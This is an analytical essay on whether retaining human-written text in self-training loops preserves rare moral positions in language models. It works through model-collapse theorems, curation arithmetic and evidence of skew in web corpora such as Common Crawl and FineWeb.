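# Skew in human-written text as a limit on preserving moral diversity in self-trained language models

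## Self-training, retained human data and moral diversity

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in existing writing, such as news stories, forum threads, textbooks, sermons and code. Some of this writing expresses moral positions, which are stances that a group of people holds on what is right, wrong or permissible, such as a view on divorce, euthanasia or what children owe their parents. Developers now also train models on text that earlier models wrote, which can gradually remove whatever is rare in the human writing. The usual safeguard is to keep human text in the training data. Researchers have studied this safeguard mostly as a way to keep models accurate and varied. They have paid less attention to whether it also protects moral positions that the human text itself seldom contains.

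### Where a model meets human data

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing called the corpus. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on demonstrations, which are sample requests paired with good answers. In the classic recipe, people write those answers by hand. Developers then use preference data, which are records of which of several answers a human rater preferred. They can train the assistant on these comparisons directly, or they can use the comparisons to train a second model that scores answers, called a reward model, and then train the assistant to score well.

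These stages use very different amounts of data. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining text. The smaller of the two assistants that answer directly received 3.4 billion tokens of demonstrations, roughly one for every 1,700 tokens of pretraining, and the versions that reason at length before answering received about 45 billion. The preference stage used between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs of answers. For SmolLM3, another small open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 8 trillion tokens in the main pretraining stage and 37.5 billion in post-training.

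Post-training data is also narrower, and much of it has no human author. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that 7,132 of the 2.1 million Olmo 3 demonstrations, about one in 300, come from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Another 302,406 come from WildChat, a log of chatbot conversations in which people wrote the questions and a model wrote the answers. For preference data, Ettinger and colleagues paired answers from a large Qwen3 model with worse answers from a much smaller one, so a difference in model size replaced a rater's judgement. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the previous generation also relied on synthetic preferences. The Olmo 3 team narrowed the data further by taking only English conversations when it sampled WildChat for its final stage. Commercial developers publish much less about their post-training data and may well employ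 many more human raters.

The term "human anchor" is ambiguous. A developer who promises to keep human data in training may mean the pretraining corpus, which is vast and includes a great deal of what people post online, or the human part of post-training, which is small and comes from volunteers or people the developer hired. The difference matters for moral questions because post-training comes last and does much to shape how an assistant answers.

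Pretraining text is no longer reliably human-written either. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a 20-trillion-token mix. The data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for that mix. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens are web text that a model rephrased, for instance by changing its style or turning it into questions and answers, so a model chose the wording even though the content came from a person.

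### Self-training and model collapse

Self-training means training a model, once or repeatedly, on text that it or an earlier model produced. Developers usually do this because human-written text is scarce. Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an estimate that about a quadrillion tokens are available in total. Model text is also cheap, and developers can specify what it contains, for example a hundred thousand worked mathematics problems.

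Some self-training is accidental, because developers scrape training data from a web that now contains a lot of model output. *Position* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that generated content made up roughly 30% of the internet in 2025. This estimate may be unreliable, since the same paper stresses how hard it has become to tell generated text from human text.

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can follow when models train on model output generation after generation. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early form, in which the model loses the rare content in the tails of its distribution, from a late form, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. Random sampling alone is enough to cause the early form. Suppose one in 100,000 of the documents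 a model generates defends some position, and a developer samples 50,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them defends the position is about 61%. In that case, a successor trained only on the sample has no example of the position to learn from.

In their text experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on the previous generation's output. Given a passage about who designed medieval parish churches, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits sorted by tail colour. In a second version, they mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each generation's training data, and performance fell only slightly.

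That second version is a simple case of anchoring: keeping human-written text or human judgements in the training mix at each round so that the model does not drift away from them. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the mix at round $t$ as

$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the distribution of the human data, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the distribution of the model's own output, and $\lambda_t$ is the synthetic fraction. With $\lambda_t = 1$ there is no anchor. With any smaller value, a position that the model has forgotten comes back into the training set at $(1-\lambda_t)$ times its share of the human data. The formula contains a term for human text and none for human opinion.

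In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested a variant in which new model text is added to the old human text instead of replacing it, which seems closer to what happens on the web. Although the human fraction shrank each round, error on held-out data stayed flat or fell in their language models, and they proved that it stays below a fixed bound in a simpler mathematical model. These experiments allow only limited inferences about people's views. The "real" text in the language experiment consisted of kindergarten-level stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a parallel experiment on photographs of faces, accumulation preserved large differences, such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to vanish from the generated images.

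Keeping real data in the training mix is now standard advice, which *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) calls widely supported. Researchers disagree about how much is enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) discusses the accumulation result alongside a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as more data is added. The two results are compatible because a model can stop improving without getting worse. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), small fixed proportions of human data are not enough, and the amount required is larger than earlier work implied.

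### What it would mean to protect a position

Preserving a moral view could mean only that a model can still express it. For example, some people believe that grown children should bring an ageing parent into their own home. A model would preserve this view in that sense if it could explain, when asked, how they would argue for it.

One could also require the model to take a moral position unprompted in a fair share of its answers. If a thousand users wrote that their widowed father could no longer cope alone, some fitting number of the replies would treat taking him in as the right thing to do. A model without the position would mention taking him in, if at all, as one care option among several. A stricter standard would require the model to express the position as its holders would, perhaps in terms of gratitude or a duty before God, rather than as an outsider might, as a cultural expectation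 that the adult child has to manage.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others. It may argue for the position fluently on request but never volunteer it, or volunteer it often in words that its holders would reject. A single prompt shows whether the model can express a view. Measuring the view's share requires sampling many answers and comparing them with a chosen benchmark, and the natural judges of the wording are the people who hold the view. Research on collapse examines whether rare content survives and sometimes how often it appears, but it covers very little about wording.

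### Population share and corpus share

The two obvious reference points for a position's fair share are population share and corpus share. Population share is the fraction of people who hold the position. Corpus share is the fraction of training text that expresses it, counting only text that takes a side on the question. Skew is a systematic gap between corpus share and population share. Population share depends on which people one counts, since a view that is rare in the Netherlands may be common worldwide. Corpus share depends on what counts as expressing a view. A post that describes a view to mock it does not express it, although it may teach a model that the view exists.

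The two shares vary independently, which gives four cases. The examples are illustrations and not measurements.

| | Common in text | Rare in text |
|---|---|---|
| **Common among people** | Stealing from a neighbour is wrong. | Grown children should marry only with their parents' consent. |
| **Rare among people** | Eating eggs and drinking milk are wrong. | Buying insurance shows a lack of trust in God. |

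A very large number of people expect couples to have their parents' consent to marry, but people seldom argue for this on English-language web pages. Vegans are few, but they have written a great deal about why they are vegan. Some Old Order Amish object to buying insurance, and they write little online.

Retaining human text plausibly helps protect the Amish view from the sampling loss described above, because the view is about as rare in the text as in the population. It doesn't correct under-representation in the text, which is the problem in the parental consent case. If 30% of people hold a position but only 3% of the relevant text expresses it, a model that reproduces its corpus perfectly through any number of generations will give the position 3%, a tenth of its population share, even without any collapse. In the vegan case, retaining human text perfectly preserves an over-representation.

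Much of the concern about skew centres on the societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and have studied most. Researchers usually use the World Values Survey to estimate the share of a population that holds a given view. Its interviewers repeatedly question nationally representative samples in many countries about family, religion, politics and morals. No comparable measure exists for the share of a corpus that expresses a given view.

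### Two claims about retained human data

Some argue that retaining human data is enough to protect minority positions, and others that it protects only positions already well represented in the text. They disagree partly because "minority" can describe a position that few people hold or one that appears in little text. Someone thinking of the Amish view and someone thinking of parental consent can therefore both be right about their own example.

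The claim that retained human data preserves moral diversity rests mostly on an inference from research on model collapse. Collapse destroys rare content, human data prevents collapse, and rare moral positions are rare content, so human data protects them. The weak step is that human data prevents collapse, because "collapse" has several meanings. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Some concern average error on real data, and others concern what happens to rare data. The results showing that human data prevents collapse are largely about average error, which can stay low while a model gets worse at the few documents that express an unusual view. Schaeffer and colleagues predict that under realistic conditions average error will not grow without limit but some rare real data will be lost, though they cannot tell how much. They add that, to their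 knowledge, nobody had connected the kinds of collapse that do not concern average error to whether old data is kept or replaced.

Even when a stability theorem covers the whole distribution, it guarantees only that the model stays close to the human-written text. A further argument is needed to show that it also preserves the views of moral minorities. That argument must rest on what the text contains or on steering, which means getting a model to answer from a stated standpoint, for example by naming a country or a faith in the prompt.

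The second claim also rests partly on inference. Jarvis and colleagues argue that collapse will reach low-resource communities first, because generated text can easily outnumber a small body of real text. In a preliminary test, they measured how well GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, predicted sentences in several languages, then added generated samples. The distributions for the languages moved closer together. However, Swedish and Polish moved most, and neither has little text online, so the test fits the argument only loosely. The test also compared languages rather than moral positions.

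They do consider the opposite view, that with enough real data the loop may settle at content "no more biased than it otherwise would be in the first generation". Defenders of the first and second claims can both accept this, but they disagree about how well the first generation, trained before any loop began, already represented the people whose views are at stake.

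## What retained human text holds a model to

Suppose a developer keeps enough human text in the training data that a self-training loop ends up no more biased than its first generation. Mathematically, that first generation is the model's best fit to the retained text. If people also choose which outputs go back into training, a rare view can fall below its share of that text, but not below a minimum set by how much human text remains.

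### The loop and its fixed point

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, analysed the following procedure. A developer trains a model on $n$ human-made examples, samples $\lambda n$ examples from it, trains the next model on both sets together, and repeats this with the same human examples every time. With unlimited data, each round looks for the parameters $\theta'$ that maximise

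$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log p_{\theta'}(x)] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta_t}}[\log p_{\theta'}(x)]$$

The left-hand term measures how well the new model predicts human data, and the right-hand term how well it predicts the current model's output. Here $\lambda$ is the ratio of synthetic to human data, so the synthetic fraction is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is one half at $\lambda=1$ and nine tenths at $\lambda=9$. Xie and Hu use $\lambda$ for the synthetic fraction itself.

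A fixed point is a distribution of outputs that a further round of retraining leaves unchanged. Proposition 4 in the paper states that the best fit to the human data, $\theta^\star$, is a fixed point for every positive $\lambda$. Suppose the current model is $\theta^\star$. Its parameters maximise the human term by definition. They also maximise the synthetic term, because no model predicts a distribution's samples better on average than that distribution itself. They therefore maximise the sum, even with 99 parts of synthetic data to one part of human data.

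A fixed point matters in practice only if models that start near it move towards it. Theorem 1 guarantees this when

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac12$$

and the first model starts close enough to $\theta^\star$. The symbol $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the human data and the best model of the chosen type. $\alpha$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from $\theta^\star$, and $L$ measures how much that sharpness can vary from one example to another. Even if the model type can match the data exactly, so that $\varepsilon=0$, the theorem covers only mixes that are less than one third synthetic.

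Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) removed that cap in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proving convergence for any $\lambda$ below $\alpha/(2L\varepsilon)$, provided $L\varepsilon<\alpha$. The closer the best model comes to the data, the more synthetic text the loop can use and still converge.

### A view that 20% of people hold and 2% of the text expresses

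Here is an invented example, which is arithmetic and not a measurement. Suppose 20% of people hold some moral view, and 2% of the human text that takes a side on the question expresses it. (The gap could come from who writes online and from which pages developers collect.) Suppose also that the model learns any mixture exactly, and that human and synthetic text take up the question equally often. If $m_t$ is the share of the model's relevant output that expresses the view, then

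$$m_{t+1}=\frac{0.02+\lambda m_t}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$, a model that has lost the view goes from 0% to 1%, 1.5% and 1.75% over three rounds, and approaches 2%. A model that starts at 20%, perhaps because the developer worked to match the population, goes to 11%, 6.5% and 4.25%, and also approaches 2%. Each round multiplies the distance from 2% by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the same rate as in the theorem by Ferbach and colleagues when the model type can match the data exactly. Starting from 20%, the model comes within 0.1 percentage points of 2% after 8 rounds at $\lambda=1$ and after 50 rounds at $\lambda=9$.

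Both shifts count as stability in the theorems, where success means matching the corpus share, not the 20%. Adding more human text of the same make-up speeds up the return to 2%. Only changing what the human data contains, for example by reweighting it, changes the share the model returns to.

The calculation also assumes that the synthetic text is a fair sample of what the model would produce. *Data Feedback Loops* reports that how much a loop amplifies bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training distribution. Developers often sample at a low temperature, which favours likely words, and Xie and Hu list this among the choices that prune rare content from a generated corpus. Suppose a single word decides which side an answer takes. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so a model that gives the view a 2% probability expresses it in about 0.04% of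 samples. With $\lambda=1$ the loop then settles just above 1%, about half the corpus share, even if nobody filters the outputs.

### When people choose which outputs to keep

Much synthetic data has passed through someone's hands before it reaches a training set. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, for instance, and the dataset JourneyDB collects the ones that users picked to enlarge. Curation means keeping only the outputs that people or a reward model prefer before training on them. Ferbach and colleagues model it as a choice among $K$ outputs, each with a reward $r(x)$ that reflects how much people like it. The rater picks output $x_k$ with probability

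$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

so an output's chance of selection is proportional to its weight, $e^{r(x)}$. If the developer trains only on the chosen outputs and $K$ is large, each output's new probability is its old one multiplied by its weight and divided by the average weight. Repeating this $t$ times produces the same distribution as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training an assistant against a reward model, with a penalty of strength $1/t$ for departing from the starting model.

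If the loop includes no human text, the model converges on the highest-reward outputs it could produce at the start, in their original proportions, and all other outputs disappear (Theorem 2.1 in the paper). In the running example, suppose raters give the view half the weight of its rival, so they pick it one time in three when they see one answer from each side. With large $K$, the odds of the view halve every round, and after ten rounds it appears in about one relevant answer in 50,000.

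With human text in the mix, equation 8 of the same paper gives the update, which can be written as

$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+\lambda\,H(x)\,p_t(x)}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the human distribution, or another fixed reference that the developer keeps, and $H$ is the factor by which curation raises or lowers the frequency of an output. For the view at half weight, with large $K$ and $\lambda=1$, this becomes

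$$m_{t+1}=0.01+\frac{0.25\,m_t}{1-0.5\,m_t}$$

Each round, the new share is half of the human text's 2% plus half of the share that survives curation. Starting at 2%, it drops to 1.51%, then 1.38%, and settles near 1.34%. At $\lambda=9$, it settles near 0.36%.

Theorem 2.3 explains in general why the loop no longer stays at 2%. If the loop starts at the human distribution, the model's outputs have a higher average weight than the human data in every later round, by at least an amount proportional to how much the weights vary. The human distribution is therefore no longer a fixed point once raters prefer some outputs to others.

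### The floor

Equation 8 also limits the loss. The curated term can never be negative, so $p_{t+1}(x)\ge p_{\text{ref}}(x)/(1+\lambda)$ for every output $x$. Adding this up over all the outputs that express a position with corpus share $q$ gives

$$m_{t+1}\;\ge\;\frac{q}{1+\lambda}$$

The floor is the human fraction of the mix multiplied by the position's share of the human text. If the model learns the mixture exactly, the floor holds in every round, for any number of candidates and however much raters dislike the position. For a rare position that raters weight at $w$ times its rival, the resting point with large $K$ is approximately $q/(1+\lambda(1-w))$. This equals $q$ when raters are indifferent ($w=1$) and falls to the floor when they never choose the position ($w=0$).

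The table shows where the example settles for different amounts of human text, with raters who weight the view at half of its rival.

| Human text in the mix | $\lambda$ | No curation | Choice between two answers | Choice among many answers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2% | 1.51% | 1.34% | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 2% | 0.50% | 0.36% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 2% | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

At $\lambda=1$, most of the shortfall from 20% comes from the text, which accounts for a factor of ten, while curation accounts for a factor of about one and a half. Curation's factor rises to about five and a half at $\lambda=9$ and exceeds the text's at $\lambda=99$. The pretraining mix of Trinity Large corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.7 if everything in it that is not synthetic counts as human. Rephrased web pages keep their human content, though, so this ratio probably overstates what the loop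 could lose. The human share of post-training data can be far smaller. If only one demonstration in 300 came from a person, as with the volunteers' conversations in Olmo 3, the floor for this view would be under 0.01%. That calculation is rougher, because post-training adjusts an existing model rather than teaching it a distribution from scratch.

Ferbach and colleagues offer a different guarantee in Theorem 2.4. If the loop starts at the reference distribution and $\lambda<1/(K-1)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, never exceeds $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$. This bounds the overall drift but does little for a rare position. With choices between two answers and $\lambda=1/2$, the bound is about 0.69, while deleting the 2% view and spreading its share over the rest would give a divergence of only 0.02. The bound would rule out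 that deletion only if synthetic text made up less than about 2% of the mix, so the view's protection comes from the floor.

In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) partly answered a question Ferbach and colleagues had left open, whether the curated mixture converges. They proved that, under mild conditions and in the limit of many candidates, it converges for any positive amount of human text. Their formula for the end point reproduces the 1.34% and 0.36% above. With a finite number of candidates $K$, their proof covers only human fractions above $(K-1)/K$, which is one half for pairs and three quarters for four candidates. The remaining cases were still open. The two-sided example needs no such theorem, because one can check convergence directly from a single number.

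They also showed that retained human text makes the loop less sensitive to small changes in raters' preferences. Without human text, a view that raters weight at 0.99 of its rival eventually vanishes, and one weighted at 1.01 eventually takes over. With $\lambda=1$, the same weights lead to shares of 1.98% and 2.02%. Anchoring therefore protects diversity by preventing a slight majority preference from becoming unanimity, but it keeps the view near its share of the corpus.

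Choosing raters who mirror the population would not necessarily close the gap. Suppose 20% of raters hold the view and always choose answers that express it, while the other 80% always choose answers that express its rival. When a rater compares one answer from each side, the view wins one time in five. With $\lambda=1$, the view's share settles at 1.26%, below the 2% it would reach with no raters. If each rater instead saw so many answers that both sides always appeared, the view would win 20% of all choices and its share would settle at 11%. Pairwise comparison favors the majority because most pairs contain no answer that expresses the view, and the majority decides most of the pairs that do.

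Zhao and colleagues let raters differ, but they represent the differences as random variation in how much people like each candidate. With many candidates, only the average weight of each output matters, so their model does not capture a consistent minority of this kind. All these calculations also assume that preferences are fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead models users whose preferences shift in response to what a generative model shows them. The 20% could then change as well, and a later survey might find fewer people who hold the view partly because the generative model seldom expressed it.

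### What average loss hides

The average error in most results on collapse is an average loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to human text that it has not seen. Suppose that one document in twenty takes a side on the question in the example. The view then appears in 0.1% of all documents. If the average loss is 2.0 and the loss on those documents doubles to 4.0, the overall average becomes

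$$0.999\times 2.0+0.001\times 4.0=2.002$$

An improvement of about 0.1% on everything else would cancel the change.

Averages can also hide large differences. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on mixtures with different proportions of human and synthetic text, in a single round rather than a loop. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of average loss, separately for each source of human text. Perplexity on European Parliament proceedings rose from 30.7 with the least synthetic text to 129.8 with the most, more than a fourfold increase. On papers from PubMed Central, a medical archive, it rose from 15.5 to 23.9, or about 1.5 times. The study compared sources, not viewpoints, but it shows that synthetic text can worsen a model's predictions more for some human writing than for others.

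### How far the theorems reach

The theorems describe an idealised learner. Theorem 1 of Bertrand and colleagues assumes unlimited samples, and both their result and the extension by Ferbach and colleagues apply only to loops that begin near the best fit. Bertrand and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, in which the model stays within a distance of $\theta^\star$ that depends on training error and shrinks as the dataset grows. This version relies on an assumption they call relatively strong, that parameters learned from finite data land close to those that unlimited data would produce. They note that their condition on $\lambda$ is sufficient for stability but may not be necessary.

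$\theta^\star$ can also differ from the human text. If a model is too small to learn a rare position, or if training stops before the model learns it, the best model that the loop returns to already lacks that position. Proposition 4 remains true, but the loop preserves the omission. The floor also fails, because its derivation assumes that the model reproduces whatever the mixture contains.

The experiments in both papers use toy datasets and images. Bertrand and colleagues retrained image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and on photographs of faces. One type of generator stayed stable on CIFAR-10 even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, but on faces it stayed stable only with less than half as much synthetic data as real. Every model diverged when trained on synthetic images alone.

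Ferbach and colleagues tested curation on CIFAR-10, whose image categories can stand in for moral positions. In each of ten rounds they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, using an image classifier to simulate human choices. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model converged on aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in its predicted category, the proportions of the categories still became unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Mixing in real images at $\lambda=1/2$ kept the proportions roughly equal. The categories were also equally common in the real data, so the experiment could not show what happens when the real data is skewed.

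Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who kept the original text and added each round's output to it, tested whether the loss stayed stable only because the dataset grew. When they grew a purely synthetic dataset at the same pace, performance still degraded, though more slowly, so the retained original text did matter. In the running example without curation, accumulation leaves the view at 2%, because each new batch has the same share as the existing pile. With curation at half weight and large $K$, each new batch has about half the pile's share. A pile of one human batch and nine curated ones would contain the view at about 0.7%, and a pile with 99 curated batches at about 0.23%. The view's share falls slowly, but it has no fixed floor because the human fraction of the pile keeps shrinking.

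Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) looked at groups of people rather than overall quality. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, they studied how the outputs of earlier models shift the training data of later ones, and concluded that training on synthetic data amplifies bias. Wording can also change while each group's share of the data stays the same. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) reports that unchecked recursive training degrades the structural richness of language.

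Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) later tested the bias claim on text in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. In each later round, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens, writing about half of the text on average, and the next model trained on the results. They scored how much the model's ability to recognise a person's profession differed between men's and women's biographies. Over five rounds this score rose from 13.18 to 19.38, and perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55.

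The improvement in perplexity is weak evidence that the model did not degrade, because it was measured on each round's own training text, which grew more predictable. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 32.1% over the same rounds. The best support for the study's claim that bias grows before general ability declines comes from a variant in which every round restarted from the model trained on human biographies. In that variant, the gap rose to 17.5 after one round, while MMLU accuracy did not change. In another variant, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples, and training continued from the previous round's model. The gap then rose to 18.8 by the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, as the model became worse at recognising professions overall.

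The experiment covered one small model, English biographies and a single kind of bias. It does not test the floor, because none of the synthetic rounds kept complete human biographies in the training data. Before any synthetic text was added, training on the human biographies alone raised the model's gap from 10.32 to 13.18.

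## Whose writing reaches a training corpus

In the worked example, retained human text pulls a model back to 2% for a view that 20% of people hold. A gap of that size can arise without anyone suppressing the view, because groups differ at every step between holding a view and having it represented in a training corpus. People have to be online and write something public that a crawler finds. Their pages must then pass the developer's filters, and the developer decides how heavily each source counts.

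### Going online and publishing

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026. According to IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026), the figure is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. The gaps by location, gender and age are smaller. Worldwide, 82% of city dwellers are online, compared with 63% of rural people. The figures are 79% for men and 74% for women, and 86% for people aged 15 to 24 and 74% for everyone else.

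The figure for low-income countries is uncertain. TV Technology's *ITU* (2025) reported that the ITU's previous edition gave 23%. The nine-point rise in one year is probably due in part to revised estimates, since the world figure rose by two points over the same period.

A corpus also contains writing from years when far fewer people had internet access. ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026) gives ITU figures from 2005, when about 15% of people were online. The share passed a quarter in 2009 and a half only in 2019. FineWeb, a large open corpus that Hugging Face built from web crawls, goes back to 2013, so most people could not have contributed to its earliest pages.

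Even among people who are online, most mainly read, watch and send messages rather than publish. The ITU's 2025 data suggest that most users have basic skills but are slower to acquire others, such as creating digital content. Mobile subscribers in high-income countries use 20 gigabytes of data a month on average, while those in low-income countries use 3.4, which is enough for messaging but discourages much else. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that an active minority of users produces most web content and that people from WEIRD societies are over-represented in that minority. They cite a 2018 article by Ricardo Baeza-Yates, which appeared before half the world was online. Evidence on who writes in public is older and scarcer than data on internet access, which are published every year.

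### What a crawl collects

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has copied parts of the public web since 2008. Filtered versions of it made up over 80% of the training text of GPT-3 and the first Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). The October 2026 archive alone holds 2.16 billion pages. A crawler begins with a list of known addresses, copies those pages and follows their links to others. Ziems and colleagues note that Common Crawl's first addresses came from a crowdsourced list and that crawls of this kind favour wikis, news sites and blogs. A public crawler does not copy private messages, closed groups or pages behind a login, and it is less likely to find a site that few others link to.

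Common Crawl records the main language of each web page, using a detector that recognises 160 languages. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl were in English, 1.35% in Turkish, 0.70% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic. English has a larger share when whole websites are counted. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* reports that 49.5% of websites were in English in August 2026, compared with 6.0% in Spanish and 5.9% in German. The English share had stayed between 49.2% and 49.7% for a year.

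*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) gives ITU estimates of the languages of internet users: 25.9% English, 19.4% Chinese, 5.2% Arabic and 4.8% Hindi. By these estimates, the July crawl has about twelve times as many English pages per English-language user as Arabic pages per Arabic-language user. This ratio counts only internet users, so differences in internet access do not explain it. It overstates the gap between English and Arabic speakers, because many Arabic speakers also post in English. Language detection may also inflate it, since *M-GATE* (2026) warns that Common Crawl probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. The number of speakers explains little of the pattern. For example, Persian has slightly more pages than Arabic although far fewer people speak it.

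Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. In the 2026 crawls that Common Crawl has tabulated, European country domains account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0% and African ones for 0.6%. Poland's domain, at 1.9%, has about three times as many pages as all the African domains combined. But 45% of pages use .com and .net, which belong to no country. Most American sites use such addresses, so these figures cannot show the American share.

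Some of the variation comes from the crawler. Brazil's domain fell from 1.40% of pages in 2021 to 0.49% in 2023, then returned to 1.41% in 2024. The British and Australian domains dropped and recovered over the same years. People in all three countries are unlikely to have written less at the same time, so the most likely cause is a change in how the crawler chose pages. The dip also appears in language counts. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, found that Portuguese made up 2.2% of a 2021 crawl and 1.15% of a 2022 crawl. A developer who relied on the 2023 crawls would have collected about a third as much from Brazilian addresses as the 2021 share suggests.

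Earlier audits found the same skew in finished datasets. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a filtered English corpus that Google researchers had made from Common Crawl. According to Ziems and colleagues, the audit found that C4 leaned heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, and that most of its documents dated from after 2011. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited text, speech and video datasets. Almeida and colleagues report that this audit found an average of less than 0.2% of the data came from South America, with no sign of improvement in recent years. South American domains account for a much larger share of crawled pages, 3%, perhaps because many of the audited datasets were collections that researchers had assembled for particular tasks.

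To address what it calls the over-representation of English, Common Crawl launched a project in December 2024 that invites speakers of other languages to submit URLs.

### Language, culture and opinion

The share of English text in a corpus does not measure the share of Western opinion, because Indians, Nigerians and Filipinos write a great deal in English, and so do governments that want a foreign audience. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb for news outlets that states own, run or heavily influence. They found 8.3 million English pages from Russian outlets, 4.6 million from Singapore's, 3.6 million from Qatar's and 2.4 million from China's. Russian and Ukrainian outlets both publish in English and take opposite positions on Crimea.

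Text in a language does not necessarily carry the views of the people who speak it. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of the corpus, and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. More than half of those pages come from outlets whose editorial line a government controls. That government may be foreign. The classification that Li and colleagues used lists Radio Free Asia, which the United States funds, as state-controlled since 2025. State media supply almost the same share of Norwegian Nynorsk pages as of Belarusian ones, 7.7%, but all of those Norwegian pages come from independent public broadcasters. Counting pages by language does not show this difference in editorial control.

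In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) argue that language is too coarse a label for culture because many languages span several regions and communities. Using only web addresses, they could assign a region to 25.6% of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. Even in the highest-confidence group, the assigned region matched the page's self-declared region in 41.4% of a sample and the server's country in 21.9%. They warn that the labels do not record where an author lives or which culture they belong to.

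Even a perfect record of authors' countries would not show which moral views a corpus contains. Egyptians disagree with one another about divorce, and a page from Egypt may be a recipe that expresses no moral view. Language and country figures are still useful as warnings, because a corpus with almost no text from a place can't contain much text arguing for views held only there.

### Sites that refuse crawlers

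A website's owner can publish a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. Compliance is voluntary, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite 2025 tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed. In September 2025 they collected these files from the million most visited websites. Of these sites, 10.6% shut out GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to gather training data, and 9.5% shut out Common Crawl's crawler. Among the thousand most visited, a quarter shut out GPTBot.

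News outlets block AI crawlers far more often, and unevenly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched 3,668 outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that grades political leaning and factual reliability, and found that 34.2% blocked GPTBot.

| Outlet's rating | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
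| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

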